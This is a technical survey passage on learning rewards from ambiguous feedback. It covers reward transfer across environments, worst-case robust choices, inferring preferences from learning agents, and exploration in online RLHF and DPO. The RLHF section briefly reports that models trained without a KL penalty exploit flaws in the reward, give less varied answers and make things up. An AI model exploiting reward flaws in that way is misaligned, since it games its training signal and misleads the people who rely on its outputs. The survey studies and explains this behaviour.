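Ambiguity about a reward can be harmless at first and cause harm later. Suppose A earns 0.6 and B earns either 0.5 or 0.3, and the assistant has never tried B. If users' tastes shift so that A earns only 0.4, the better choice depends on what B earns. The assistant can still find out if it continues to get feedback. The danger is greater when a robot learns its reward in a simulator and then uses it in the real world, where it may no longer get feedback.

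Suppose the data can't reveal how reward is divided among an action's random outcomes, and the probabilities of those outcomes change in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the original data and gives the action that average in the new environment.

A delivery robot uses a road that is equally likely to be clear or busy. The true reward is 5 either way. A false reward of 105 for a clear road and −95 for a busy one has the same average, so it predicts the same behaviour. In a second town, the road is clear 60% of the time. The true average is still 5, but the false one is 0.6 × 105 − 0.4 × 95 = 25. Another false reward, −520 for a clear road and 530 for a busy one, also averages 5 in the first town but averages −100 in the second.

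The numbers have to be extreme because the change between the towns is small. The theorem allows rewards of any size, but a designer can often limit them. If the designer knew that all rewards lay between 0 and 10, any reward that fitted the first town would average between 4 and 6 in the second, and the error could be at most 1.

The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, a clear road and a busy one must earn the same, and redistribution is impossible. Restricting the reward in this way is safe only if the outcome doesn't matter to the user.

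Even then, potential shaping can cause trouble. Suppose the rewards at Start are attached to two buttons. Button 1 earns 0 and leads to Outline, and button 2 earns 5 and leads to Done. Under the shaped reward, they earn 7 and 3 respectively. An engineer then swaps the buttons' destinations but leaves their rewards unchanged. Button 2 is now worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 under the true reward and button 1 is worth 0, but under the shaped reward button 2 is worth 3 and button 1 is worth 7. An agent that had learned the shaped reward would therefore press button 1 and get 0 instead of 14.

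The mistake arises because shaping gave button 1 a bonus for leading to Outline, and the bonus stayed with the button when its destination changed. If the reward could depend on the next state, the bonus would change with the destination, and shaping would remain harmless.

Observing people in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity before the agent relies on its learned reward elsewhere. Amin and Singh prove that if the learner can set up any environment, a small number of them is enough to identify the reward of a person who acts optimally, apart from its scale and an added constant, provided the states are not all equally good. A poorly chosen environment provides less information. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a reward learned in one grid layout works in a second, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the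 first.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments one at a time. Their learner first tries each available one in turn, then requests demonstrations where it expects to learn most about the parts of the reward it knows least well. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. If none of the available environments can resolve some ambiguity in the reward, part of the error in a new environment will persist however much data the learner collects.

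### Acting well under every reward that fits

An agent may have to act before anyone can resolve the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose calculating the largest loss each choice could incur under any reward that fits, then making the choice with the smallest such loss. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task.

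This is more forgiving than the test of Skalse and colleagues, which the data fail if two fitting rewards have different best actions. Suppose one reward gives three actions 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The best action differs, but an agent that takes the first action loses at most 0.1. Randomly choosing between the first two actions can lower this worst-case loss to about 0.09, if the agent takes the second action one time in eleven. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest choosing between them with equal probability, which would lose 0.5 under the first reward.

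They also built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences consistent with the feedback and reports the midpoint. In a small driving example with six pieces of feedback, the difference could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have given an error as large as 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the feedback wasn't enough to tell which policy was better. The algorithm was useful mainly because it showed how large this uncertainty was.

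The robust choice can depend heavily on which rewards the designer allows. In the gambling example, the agent can learn from noiseless comparisons only that a win is worth more than 0. If the designer allows values up to 100, refusing the gamble could lose 45 points on average, while accepting could lose at most 5. If the limit is 12, refusing could lose only 1. So with the same data, the agent should lean towards gambling when the limit is 100 and towards refusing when it is 12.

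Lazzati and Metelli's rule is for making a single choice from a fixed set of data, and an agent that applied it every day could stop learning. In the three-option example, choosing A loses 0.3 whichever hypothesis is true. Choosing B or C could lose 0.7, and picking between them at random would lose 0.35 on average. The robust choice is therefore A, but the agent learns nothing from choosing A, so it would choose A again the next day.

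The rule works better in the two-option example, where either option alone could lose 0.3 but an even mixture loses only 0.15 on average under each hypothesis. An agent using this mixture would try B about half the time and soon learn which hypothesis was true, even though the rule assigns no value to information. In the three-option example, the agent could still treat the worst-case loss of 0.3 a round as a reason to ask for more feedback. A's steady record of approvals would never give it that reason.

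## What can be learned by watching someone who already acts well?

An assistant that learns too little from its own drafts can also watch the user. But the user may still be finding out what they like. Someone who joins a film service might sample several genres before settling on thrillers. They act on their current estimates, as the agents in earlier sections did, and an observer sees their choices but not how much they enjoyed each film.

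Suppose the person tries thrillers and comedies for three evenings, then watches thrillers for the next 997. The long run of thrillers shows that this person prefers them, but it would look the same whether comedies were nearly as good or unbearable. People who find their favourite sooner therefore provide less evidence about how much they like the alternatives.

### What an observer can recover

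*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an observer can infer about a learner's reward function. In each round, the learner takes an action and sees the resulting reward, while the observer sees only the situation and the action.

They model the learner in two ways. The first model requires only that the learner's regret grow more slowly than time, so that its average loss per round approaches zero. In the second, the learner's reward estimates converge to the truth, but it chooses noisily, with the probability of picking an option rising exponentially with its estimated reward. This noise never fades, so the learner keeps picking inferior options at a steady rate and its regret grows in proportion to time. The second model is therefore not a special case of the first.

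The observer's error can also be measured in three ways, each summed over all rounds. The most lenient measure is the reward lost by someone who acts on the observer's guess. Another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the noisy behaviour predicted from the guess and that predicted from the true reward. The strictest is the largest error in the guessed reward of any action. An observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

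| Measure of error | Learner with vanishing regret | Noisy chooser whose estimates converge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost by acting on the guess | Success is possible | Conjectured |
| Mismatch in predicted noisy behaviour | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Largest error in any action's reward | Impossible | Success is possible |

The table is the same whether the learner faces one situation repeatedly or many different ones, but with many, the last two measures give less weight to situations the learner rarely visits.

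A simple predictor is enough to achieve the success in the first row. It assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. Acting on this guess means copying the learner one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the copy loses at most 1 point more than the learner. With many situations, the copy repeats the last action the learner took in each, and the extra loss is at most 1 point per situation. The guess is useful for imitation, but it doesn't distinguish between the other actions.

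To prove the impossibility results, Abdel Sadek and colleagues imagine a learner who always chooses A. This learner has no regret if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, or if both are worth 0.5. The observer sees the same choices in both cases. Its safest guess is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which is wrong by 0.25 in every round whichever case is true. Any other guess does worse in one of them. The two rewards add up to 1 in both cases, so the error doesn't come from the harmless ambiguity of adding a constant to every reward.

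A learner who chooses noisily never stops sampling B, so an observer who knows the noise level can infer the differences in reward from how often the learner picks each option, as it could if the learning were finished. The learner's early choices reflect poor estimates, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. If the learner's total estimation error grows like the square root of time, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor. This guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every option, and it is weak when some option is rarely chosen.

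The two remaining entries are conjectures that the error grows no faster than the square root of time. With a single situation, the result for the largest error already implies a weaker version. If no reward estimate is off by more than 0.1, the option the observer ranks first is at most 0.2 worse than the best. How fast the error grows in this case is still an open question, especially when the learner picks some options very rarely.

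All the positive results assume that the learner ends up doing well or judging rewards correctly. If the learner gives up on B after one bad experience, as a greedy agent might, an observer who copies the learner's last action will copy the mistake.

### Watching before the person settles

The learner in the impossibility proof happens to start with a best option and never tries another. A learner that can't count on such luck has to explore, and how long it keeps trying an option is evidence of how good that option is. An option it drops after 10 tries is probably much worse than one it drops after 1,000.

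Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show how an observer who never sees a reward can estimate how much worse an option is from when a learner drops it. One of the learners they study tries all its options in turn and drops an option when its average reward falls too far behind the leader's. The required gap shrinks as the data accumulate, according to a formula that the observer knows. When the learner drops an option, the actual gap must therefore be close to the required one. In a run of 10,000 rounds, an option dropped after 300 tries would be about 0.5 worse than the best, and one dropped after 1,200 tries would be about 0.25 worse.

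The method also works for a learner that adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. When this learner switches between two options, their totals must be about equal, so an observer can work out the difference between the averages from the difference between the bonuses.

To infer the gap between each option's average reward and the best option's, the observer has to know which algorithm the learner uses. A learner that picks options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one with the best average can achieve vanishing regret on every problem, yet the observer can learn nothing about the sizes of the gaps from its choices. An observer who knows the algorithm but not how cautious its settings are can still recover the gaps' relative sizes, such as one being twice as large as another.

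Guo and colleagues also prove a limit for every learner and every observer. If the learner tries an inferior option n times on average, the observer's expected error for that option can't be guaranteed to fall below 1/(16√n). This is unsurprising, since even someone who saw all n rewards could estimate the option's average reward only to within about 1/√n.

With two options, the observer's error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the gap to the learner's regret, so halving the error requires a learner with four times as much regret. An efficient learner's regret grows only logarithmically. Watching it for a million rounds instead of a thousand cuts the error by less than a third, and halving the error would take a trillion rounds. In simulations with two options worth 1 and 0.5, the squared error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to regret. With four options,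 the worst one was the hardest to estimate because the learner tried it least.

The limit is stricter when the observer watches a greedy learner. If the learner tries B once and never returns to it, n stays at 1 and the observer's error need not shrink.

An observer might aim only to find out what the learner believes. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study learners that randomise, such as those using Thompson sampling. They infer the reward gaps that the learner currently believes in from the probability with which it picks each option. This works only while the learner still divides its choices between options, because once it picks one option almost every time, very different beliefs produce nearly the same behaviour. The learner's beliefs may also be false, so recovering them can explain why a person avoids B without showing whether B is good.

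### Why difficult decisions reveal more

Even someone who has finished learning can reveal how strong their preferences are if they have to decide without knowing the outcome. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If tests were always conclusive, every sensible doctor would treat the ill patients and send the others home, so their decisions couldn't show how much worse they thought it was to miss a heart attack than to treat someone unnecessarily.

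When the evidence is uncertain, the best rule is to treat a patient if the probability of a heart attack exceeds some threshold, which depends on how bad a missed heart attack is compared with an unnecessary treatment. A doctor with a threshold of 20% considers a missed heart attack four times as bad, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If an observer sees the doctor treat a patient at 22% and decline to treat one at 18%, this ratio must lie between about 3.5 and 4.6.

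Only decisions near the threshold narrow the range. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then by the theorem about 370 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 3,700, and if every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough.

This is the same principle by which choices between gambles reveal how large differences in reward are, but here the gambles arise in the doctor's ordinary work. The doctor doesn't have to choose at random or make mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell also allow for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence. If the observer knows what the doctor ignores, the required number of decisions has the same form. If the observer doesn't know, the number can grow with the inverse square of the desired precision, and the observer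 needs extra assumptions to identify the threshold.

The observer must know how likely each patient is to be ill, which is a strong requirement. The method can mislead if the doctor is still learning to judge risk. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 20% thinks that patients with a 10% risk have a 20% risk. The observer would put the threshold at 10% and conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor actually considers it four times as bad.

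Poor planning can be informative for a similar reason. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which a far-sighted driver merges the same way whether they like high or low speeds. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like high speeds and stays in lane if they don't. In simulated decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested could reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality, but the observer had to know which kind it was watching. Treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy could give a worse estimate than ignoring their behaviour.

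### When the observer can intervene

In the impossibility proof, the observer couldn't tell whether A was worth 1 point more than B or the same. With a small payment for choosing B, the observer could soon tell which was true. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, prove that an observer can use payments to learn the rewards of any learner whose regret vanishes quickly enough, apart from an added constant. After each round, the observer lowers the payment for the option the learner chose and raises the payments for the others. The average payments approach levels that make the learner indifferent between the options. If A is worth 1 point more than B, the payment for B ends up 1 point higher than the payment for A.

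Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives a bound that grows in proportion to the number of options rather than its cube, so with ten options it is about a hundredth the size of the earlier bound. Both methods assume that payments add to the learner's reward on a known scale, which is more plausible for a trader than for someone choosing a film.

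A helper can instead change what the person experiences. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who suggests an option in each round and a robot that decides which option to carry out. The person then sees the result and its reward, while the robot sees only the suggestions. Unlike in the assistance games discussed earlier, the person does not start out knowing the goal.

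The robot can make up for a person who doesn't explore. It keeps trying every option, though less and less often, and otherwise carries out whatever the person has suggested most often. The person therefore keeps seeing rewards from every option, and the average for each one approaches its true value. As long as the person suggests the option with the highest average more often than any other, the team's average regret falls to zero, a property called consistency.

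If the person already knew what they liked, the robot could skip the exploration and carry out their most frequent suggestion. As long as the person suggested the best option more often than any other single option, the robot's total expected regret would stay finite however long they continued.

The same robot can get stuck if the person is a greedy learner. Suppose, as in the two-option example, that B is better than A but a bad first experience of B leads the person to suggest A. Once the robot also settles on A, the person learns nothing more about B and keeps suggesting A, and the robot counts each suggestion as further evidence that A is best. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems this happens with positive probability, so the average regret doesn't fall to zero.

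They then simulated the problem with four options over 50 rounds. Each option paid either 1 or 0, with a success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. The robot was a neural network trained to help one type of simulated person, and they tested each pairing on 100,000 runs. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward, compared with the person acting alone.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot trained for that strategy | Robot trained for someone who already knows their preferences |
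|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average, occasionally at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Picks optimistically, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew their preferences made things worse in four of the five cases. For three of the five strategies, its estimate of the rewards was worse after watching five choices than at the start. Even a robot trained for the right strategy slightly harmed the near-optimal learner, but Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since the robot could have avoided any harm by copying every suggestion.

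The robot's help most benefited one of the worst learners, a person who switches options after every failure. Without help, this person never settles on the best option, so their regret grows in proportion to time. But the robot can tell from each suggestion exactly whether the last attempt succeeded, so it can learn which option is best itself. With its help, the person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. Across the strategies tested, regret with help was lower when the person's early suggestions carried more information about which option was best.

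These results come from simulated people whose strategies the robot had trained on, and nobody knows a real user's strategy that precisely. Training on the wrong strategy often did harm, although training on the first strategy in the table also helped with the other three that were far from optimal.

A recommender system faces the same problem when it cannot observe users' rewards. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies users who reject options that look clearly worse and learn from the ones they accept. The paper proves that cutting the system's chance of choosing the wrong option from 10% to 1% can take about ten times as many interactions.

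Good advice can reduce the evidence an adviser learns from. In *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), a recommender learns from the times users ignore its recommendations. Once the recommendations are moderately accurate, users nearly always follow them, because the recommender has information they lack. Its estimates then almost stop improving, and users' total losses keep growing nearly in proportion to time.

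## Does training a language model on comparisons of its own answers leave it stuck?

A language model that trains on comparisons of its own answers can run into the same problem as a recommender whose advice everyone follows. Once the model gives almost the same answer every time, people have little to compare.

In each round of online RLHF, the current language model writes two answers to a request, and a person or another language model picks the better one. The trainer refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high estimated reward, with a penalty for departing from the reference policy (the language model before preference training). The adjusted model writes the next pair of answers.

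This loop is a greedy, best-fit agent, so a decoy could trap it. In the two-option example, now with rewards in place of approval rates, answer A is worth 0.6, and answer B is worth 0.9 under hypothesis 1 and 0.3 under hypothesis 2. If hypothesis 1 is true, people who follow the Bradley-Terry model would still prefer A in 43% of comparisons, so the first vote could easily favour hypothesis 2. If the model then always gave the answer it ranked first, it would write A twice in every round, and comparing A with itself can't show which hypothesis is true.

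The penalty changes this, although trainers use it for other reasons. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) mention in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that models trained without a penalty often exploit flaws in the reward, give less varied answers and make things up.

### Why every answer keeps a share

For a single request, the trainer looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over the model's answers a, of

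R(a) − β ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)).

Here R(a) is the estimated reward, π(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and π_ref(a) is the probability under the reference policy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, and β is the penalty strength. The best policy is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, rearrange the formula to get R(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z, and substitute it into the objective. The result is β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

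Suppose the reference gives A and B equally often, β is 0.1, and the model has adopted the decoy. A's weight is then 0.5 × e⁶, or about 202, and B's is 0.5 × e³, or about 10. So the model still gives B 4.7% of the time, even though B has a lower reward under the decoy.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does Z, which is an average of such exponentials. No answer's probability can therefore differ from its reference value by more than a factor of e^(1/β). *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this property. At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, so an answer that the reference gives 1% of the time keeps a probability of at least 0.37%, however wrong its reward estimate is. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the same answer could appear as rarely as once in 2.2 million tries.

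This minimum is the same in every round, whatever happened before, so the chance that an answer never appears again is zero. The model will keep producing both A and B, and people will eventually compare them often enough to find out which is better. The penalty therefore rules out permanent confounding among answers the reference can give, provided the reward model can represent the true rewards. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all the answers' rewards, but that constant cancels when we divide by Z.

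An answer that the reference never gives stays at zero, because no reward can raise a probability of zero by multiplying it.

### The case that greedy sampling is enough

In this literature, "greedy" means using the current reward estimate with no bonus for uncertainty. The model still draws its answers at random from the policy above. Wu and colleagues study a loop that compares an answer from the current model with one from the reference. They assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the true reward function is on a finite list of candidates. They prove that regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They prove a similar result for preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, such as circular ones, where the goal becomes a policy that no rival can beat.

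Their regret measures how far a model's reward minus penalty falls below that of the best policy under the true rewards. That policy is random. In the example, if hypothesis 1 is true and β is 0.1, the best policy gives A 4.7% of the time. Each A earns 0.3 less than B would have, but a model that follows this policy has no regret by this measure. If regret counted reward alone, the model would lose about 14 points per thousand answers for as long as it ran. Under the penalised measure, some exploration therefore adds no regret.

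Regret grows slowly because small errors in the reward estimate lose very little per round. Suppose the reference gives A and B equally often, β is 1, and B's true reward is 0.3 higher than A's. A model that estimates this gap at 0.2 loses 0.0012 points a round, and one that estimates it at 0.25 loses 0.0003, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. After t comparisons the typical error is proportional to 1/√t, which makes the loss per round proportional to 1/t. The total regret therefore grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which is roughly logarithmic in t.

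This argument depends on the limit on how far probabilities can move. Earlier versions of the model generated the data, but the estimate has to be accurate for the answers that matter now. No version can depart too far from the reference, so none of those answers can have been too rare in the data. Accounting for how rare they could have been puts a factor of (1/β) × e^(2/β) into the bound. The factor is about 7 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. A policy of this form can't lose more than 2 points a round anyway, so at β = 0.1 the bound adds no information for the first few billion rounds. Wu and colleagues write that they don't know whether the exponential factor is fundamental.

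Wang and colleagues have since improved the analysis of the same algorithm. The earlier bound also included the eluder dimension, which measures how often a fitted model can still mispredict new answers and can be very large for flexible models. The new bound replaces it with another logarithm of the number of rounds but keeps the exponential factor.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures something different. Someone who uses a reward model to select a single answer needs to know only which answer is best, so Kang counts the reward lost by taking the top-ranked answer. The total stays finite however long training continues. Both answers in each comparison come from the current model. (Kang presents this as Wu and colleagues' procedure, though theirs takes one from the reference.)

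For this result, Kang assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that, under every candidate, the best answer to each request beats all the others by at least some fixed margin. A candidate that ranks the wrong answer first must therefore differ from the true function by at least some minimum amount. Because the current model keeps giving every answer, its comparisons provide evidence against that candidate at or above some minimum average rate. The chance that the candidate still fits best falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the sum of the expected losses is finite.

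The two-option example satisfies these conditions, with a margin of 0.3 under either hypothesis.

The margin is a strong requirement for a real reward model, though Kang calls the conditions minor and realistic. Suppose two settings of a neural network's weights rank different answers first. If we move the weights smoothly from one setting to the other, the top-ranked answer must change at some point, where two answers tie. The margin assumption rules out such ties for every candidate reward, so it suits a short list of separate hypotheses much better than a network whose weights can take any value in a range.

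The theorem doesn't strictly cover Kang's simulation either, because the fitted reward function was allowed to rate all six possible answers equally. The true reward function did have a margin, because Kang generated random problems until one had a large enough gap, which took 47 tries. On that problem, the loss from the top-ranked answer had almost vanished well before round 100 at penalty strengths of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The requests also varied, which helps a greedy agent in any case.

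### The case that it isn't

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that a closely related loop can fail for a very long time. They study online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. By the formula for the best policy, the difference between two answers' rewards is

β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

The trainer can substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model and fit the language model directly to people's choices. This produces the same policies as fitting the reward first, if both methods optimise exactly over matching sets of candidates.

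The counterexample has two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 1/2. The reference policy gives the better answer with small probability ε = e^(−1/(8β)). Training starts from the reference policy, and both answers in each comparison are sampled from the current model. With probability at least 1 − 2ε, both are the worse answer. The predicted difference in reward is then zero under every policy, so every policy fits the comparison equally well.

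The proof breaks this tie by leaving the model at the reference, a natural choice because comparing an answer with itself provides nothing to learn from. The chance of sampling the better answer is then the same in the next round. There is about a 37% chance that the better answer doesn't appear in the first 1/(2ε) rounds, where 1/(2ε) = 0.5 × e^(1/(8β)). If it doesn't, the model stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of reward minus penalty throughout those rounds.

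At β = 0.02, the delay is about 260 rounds, and at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. The actual shortfall in both cases is about 0.37 a round, roughly three times the guaranteed minimum. At β = 0.05 the formula gives only six rounds, and the result doesn't apply for β above about 0.087. These figures assume rewards between 0 and 1. The policy depends on the size of reward differences relative to β, so a setting that looks moderate can be very weak if rewards differ by tens of points.

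In the counterexample, Xie and colleagues make the better answer rarer in the reference policy as β falls. If they had kept its probability at about 1 in 500, its value for β = 0.02, lowering β would not have lengthened the wait, because the model would still have been sampling from the same reference policy.

The penalty strength β determines which rare answers are worth finding. Always giving an answer with reference probability ε incurs a penalty of β ln(1/ε). At β = 0.02, the better answer's penalty is 0.125, well below the 0.5 points of reward it adds. With a weaker penalty, even rarer answers become worth finding, and a model that samples passively takes longer to sample them.

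### When the model hides the better answer from itself

A model can also go a long time without another comparison between two answers when the reference gives both equally often. The table shows the average wait for another comparison between A and B when hypothesis 1 is true and the model has adopted the decoy after an unlucky vote.

| Penalty strength β | Chance that the model gives B | Average wait if both answers come from the model | Average wait if one comes from the reference |
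|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 11 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 200 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.02 | 3 in 10 million | 1.6 million rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 trillion | 5 trillion rounds | 2 rounds |

In this case the reference is fixed, and the delay grows exponentially as β falls, because the model follows its estimate more closely and less often gives the answer that would correct that estimate. At β = 0.02, a person who used the top-ranked answer would lose about 490,000 points while waiting for another informative comparison. This is consistent with Kang's theorem, which guarantees only that the total loss is finite.

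Taking one answer from the reference solves this problem. Half of the comparisons are then between A and B regardless of what the model has learned, and B would overtake A after about 27 more rounds on average. Xie and colleagues similarly warn that taking both answers from the current model can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference covers the good answers well. Their proposed algorithm therefore takes one answer from the reference, although their experiments with language models took both from the current model.

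The same remedy would not help in their two-answer counterexample. The current model is identical to the reference until the better answer is sampled, so the two sampling schemes are the same until then.

### How the results fit together

The results don't contradict each other.

| Result | Source of the two answers | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current model and reference | Shortfall in reward minus penalty | Total grows logarithmically, with a factor exponential in 1/β |
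| Kang | Both from current model | Reward lost by the top-ranked answer | Total is finite, with a bound exponential in 1/β |
| Xie and colleagues | Both from current model | Shortfall in reward minus penalty | Can stay at 1/8 or more for 0.5 × e^(1/(8β)) rounds |

The upper bounds are far too large to contradict the lower bound. At β = 0.02, the exponential factor in the bound of Wu and colleagues is about 10⁴⁵, while the counterexample requires a delay of only about 260 rounds. Kang's bound contains a factor of at least e^(4/β) if rewards can differ by a full point. A loop can therefore have logarithmic or even finite total regret in the long run and still learn nothing useful during any affordable training run, which makes the learner slow rather than stuck.

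The counterexample also partly answers the question Wu and colleagues leave open. Their algorithm starts from the reference and would collect the same uninformative comparisons, so if ties leave the model unchanged, it would have the same delay. Any guarantee for their algorithm that covers every possible reference must therefore include some factor exponential in 1/β. (This is an inference from the two papers.) That factor could still be far smaller than the one in their bound.

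Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor by taking one answer from the current model and the other from an exploration policy. They assume access to an exploration policy whose answers vary in every direction of the features that determine people's preferences. Their bound on regret then grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and it is proportional to 1/β instead of exponential in 1/β. The proof also works for many penalties other than Kullback-Leibler divergence.

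In exchange, the bound is inversely proportional to how well the exploration policy covers its least covered direction. If the two answers in the counterexample have separate features and the reference serves as the exploration policy, this coverage is ε, and dividing by it brings back a factor of e^(1/(8β)). The assumption therefore helps only if the trainer has a better source of varied answers than the reference. Lee and colleagues suggest using several language models, or sampling one model at different temperatures, which control how random its answers are.

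An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the change from one regime to the other. It used a small problem with three kinds of request, three possible answers and five candidate reward functions, run for 5,000 rounds with β ranging from 2 down to 0.0005. The learner saw rewards directly, not comparisons. When the penalty was strong or moderate, greedy sampling had much lower regret than a method that gave uncertain answers a bonus. When the penalty was very weak, the greedy learner could keep giving mostly inferior answers, and the bonus method did better.

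### What the proofs assume about training

An answer with a positive probability in theory may never be sampled in practice. No company will draw 10 trillion samples, and many systems exclude the least likely words when they generate text, which makes some answers impossible. Training also often uses a few large batches instead of millions of small updates. Xie and colleagues, for example, used three rounds in their language-model experiments. If a type of answer is too rare to appear in any batch, a guarantee that it would eventually appear doesn't help.

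However, a language model doesn't need to produce the same text twice, because a reward model can learn from one polite refusal how people will judge another, and can apply what it learns from one request to others. Learning therefore depends on how often whole types of answer appear. The theory allows for this generalisation through its list of candidate reward functions, but it assumes that the list contains the true one.

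It also assumes that the trainer finds the exact best fit and best policy, but real training only approximates both. If an update pushes an answer's probability below the minimum that the formula allows, the argument that the answer will keep appearing no longer holds. Even in Kang's small simulation, the numerical optimiser wasn't guaranteed to find the best fit.

The most important assumption is that the reward model can represent the true rewards. Without it, the model can stay wrong forever even though every answer keeps appearing. Suppose short, medium and long answers have true rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1, but the reward model can only fit reward as a straight-line function of length. The reference policy gives short and medium answers 49.5% of the time each and long answers 1% of the time, and β is 0.1. The best policy would give long answers 75% of the time.

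If training starts with a large batch of comparisons between the reference model's answers, almost all the informative ones pair a short answer with a medium one. The short answer usually wins, so the fitted line slopes downwards with length and ranks long answers last. The adjusted model then gives long answers only about five times in a million. People tend to prefer long answers when they see them, but these votes are far too few to change the slope, and further training makes long answers even rarer. Taking one answer in each comparison from the reference wouldn't reverse the slope either, because the reference seldom gives long answers. If people compared all three lengths equally often, the same straight-line model would slope upwards and correctly rank long answers first.

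## Does deliberate exploration by the model improve what it learns?

The counterexample from Xie and colleagues shows that a language model sampling passively can take a very long time to find a rare good answer. A trainer can instead change what the model writes, or which of its answers people compare, so that each vote carries more information.

### A bonus for unfamiliar answers

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which adds one term to online DPO. After each round, the trainer looks for the policy π that minimises

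DPO loss + α × (sum of ln π(a) over the answers a drawn from the reference policy).

The DPO loss is low when the rewards implied by the policy fit people's choices. The new term is low when the policy gives little probability to answers that the reference often gives. The number α sets the weight of the new term.

Moving probability away from familiar answers doesn't look like optimism about rewards, but the formula for the best policy shows that it is. If π is the best policy under a reward R, then

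β ln π(a) = R(a) + β ln π_ref(a) − β ln Z,

where β ln Z is the highest value of reward minus penalty that any policy can reach under R. The middle term is the same for every hypothesis. To make ln π(a) small for the reference's answers, the trainer must therefore choose a hypothesis under which the best achievable value is far above what those answers earn. When several hypotheses fit the votes about equally well, XPO acts on the one that promises the largest improvement over the reference. If the promise is true, the model gains reward. If it is false, the model gives the overrated answers, people vote against them, and the hypothesis stops fitting.

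In the counterexample, the reference policy and the best policy fit comparisons of the common answer with itself equally well. But with β at 0.02, that answer's log probability is about −0.002 under the reference policy and −19 under the best one, so any positive α breaks the tie. The model gives the rare answer in the next round, whereas plain DPO could easily take 260 rounds to do so.

The bonus doesn't always favour one hypothesis over another. In the two-option example, B's reward is 0.3 higher than A's under one hypothesis and 0.3 lower under the other. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the possible improvement over it is the same under both hypotheses. XPO still learns which hypothesis is true, but only because it takes one answer in each comparison from the reference policy.

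Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs to come within s of the best achievable value grows roughly in proportion to

C × ln(number of candidate policies) / s².

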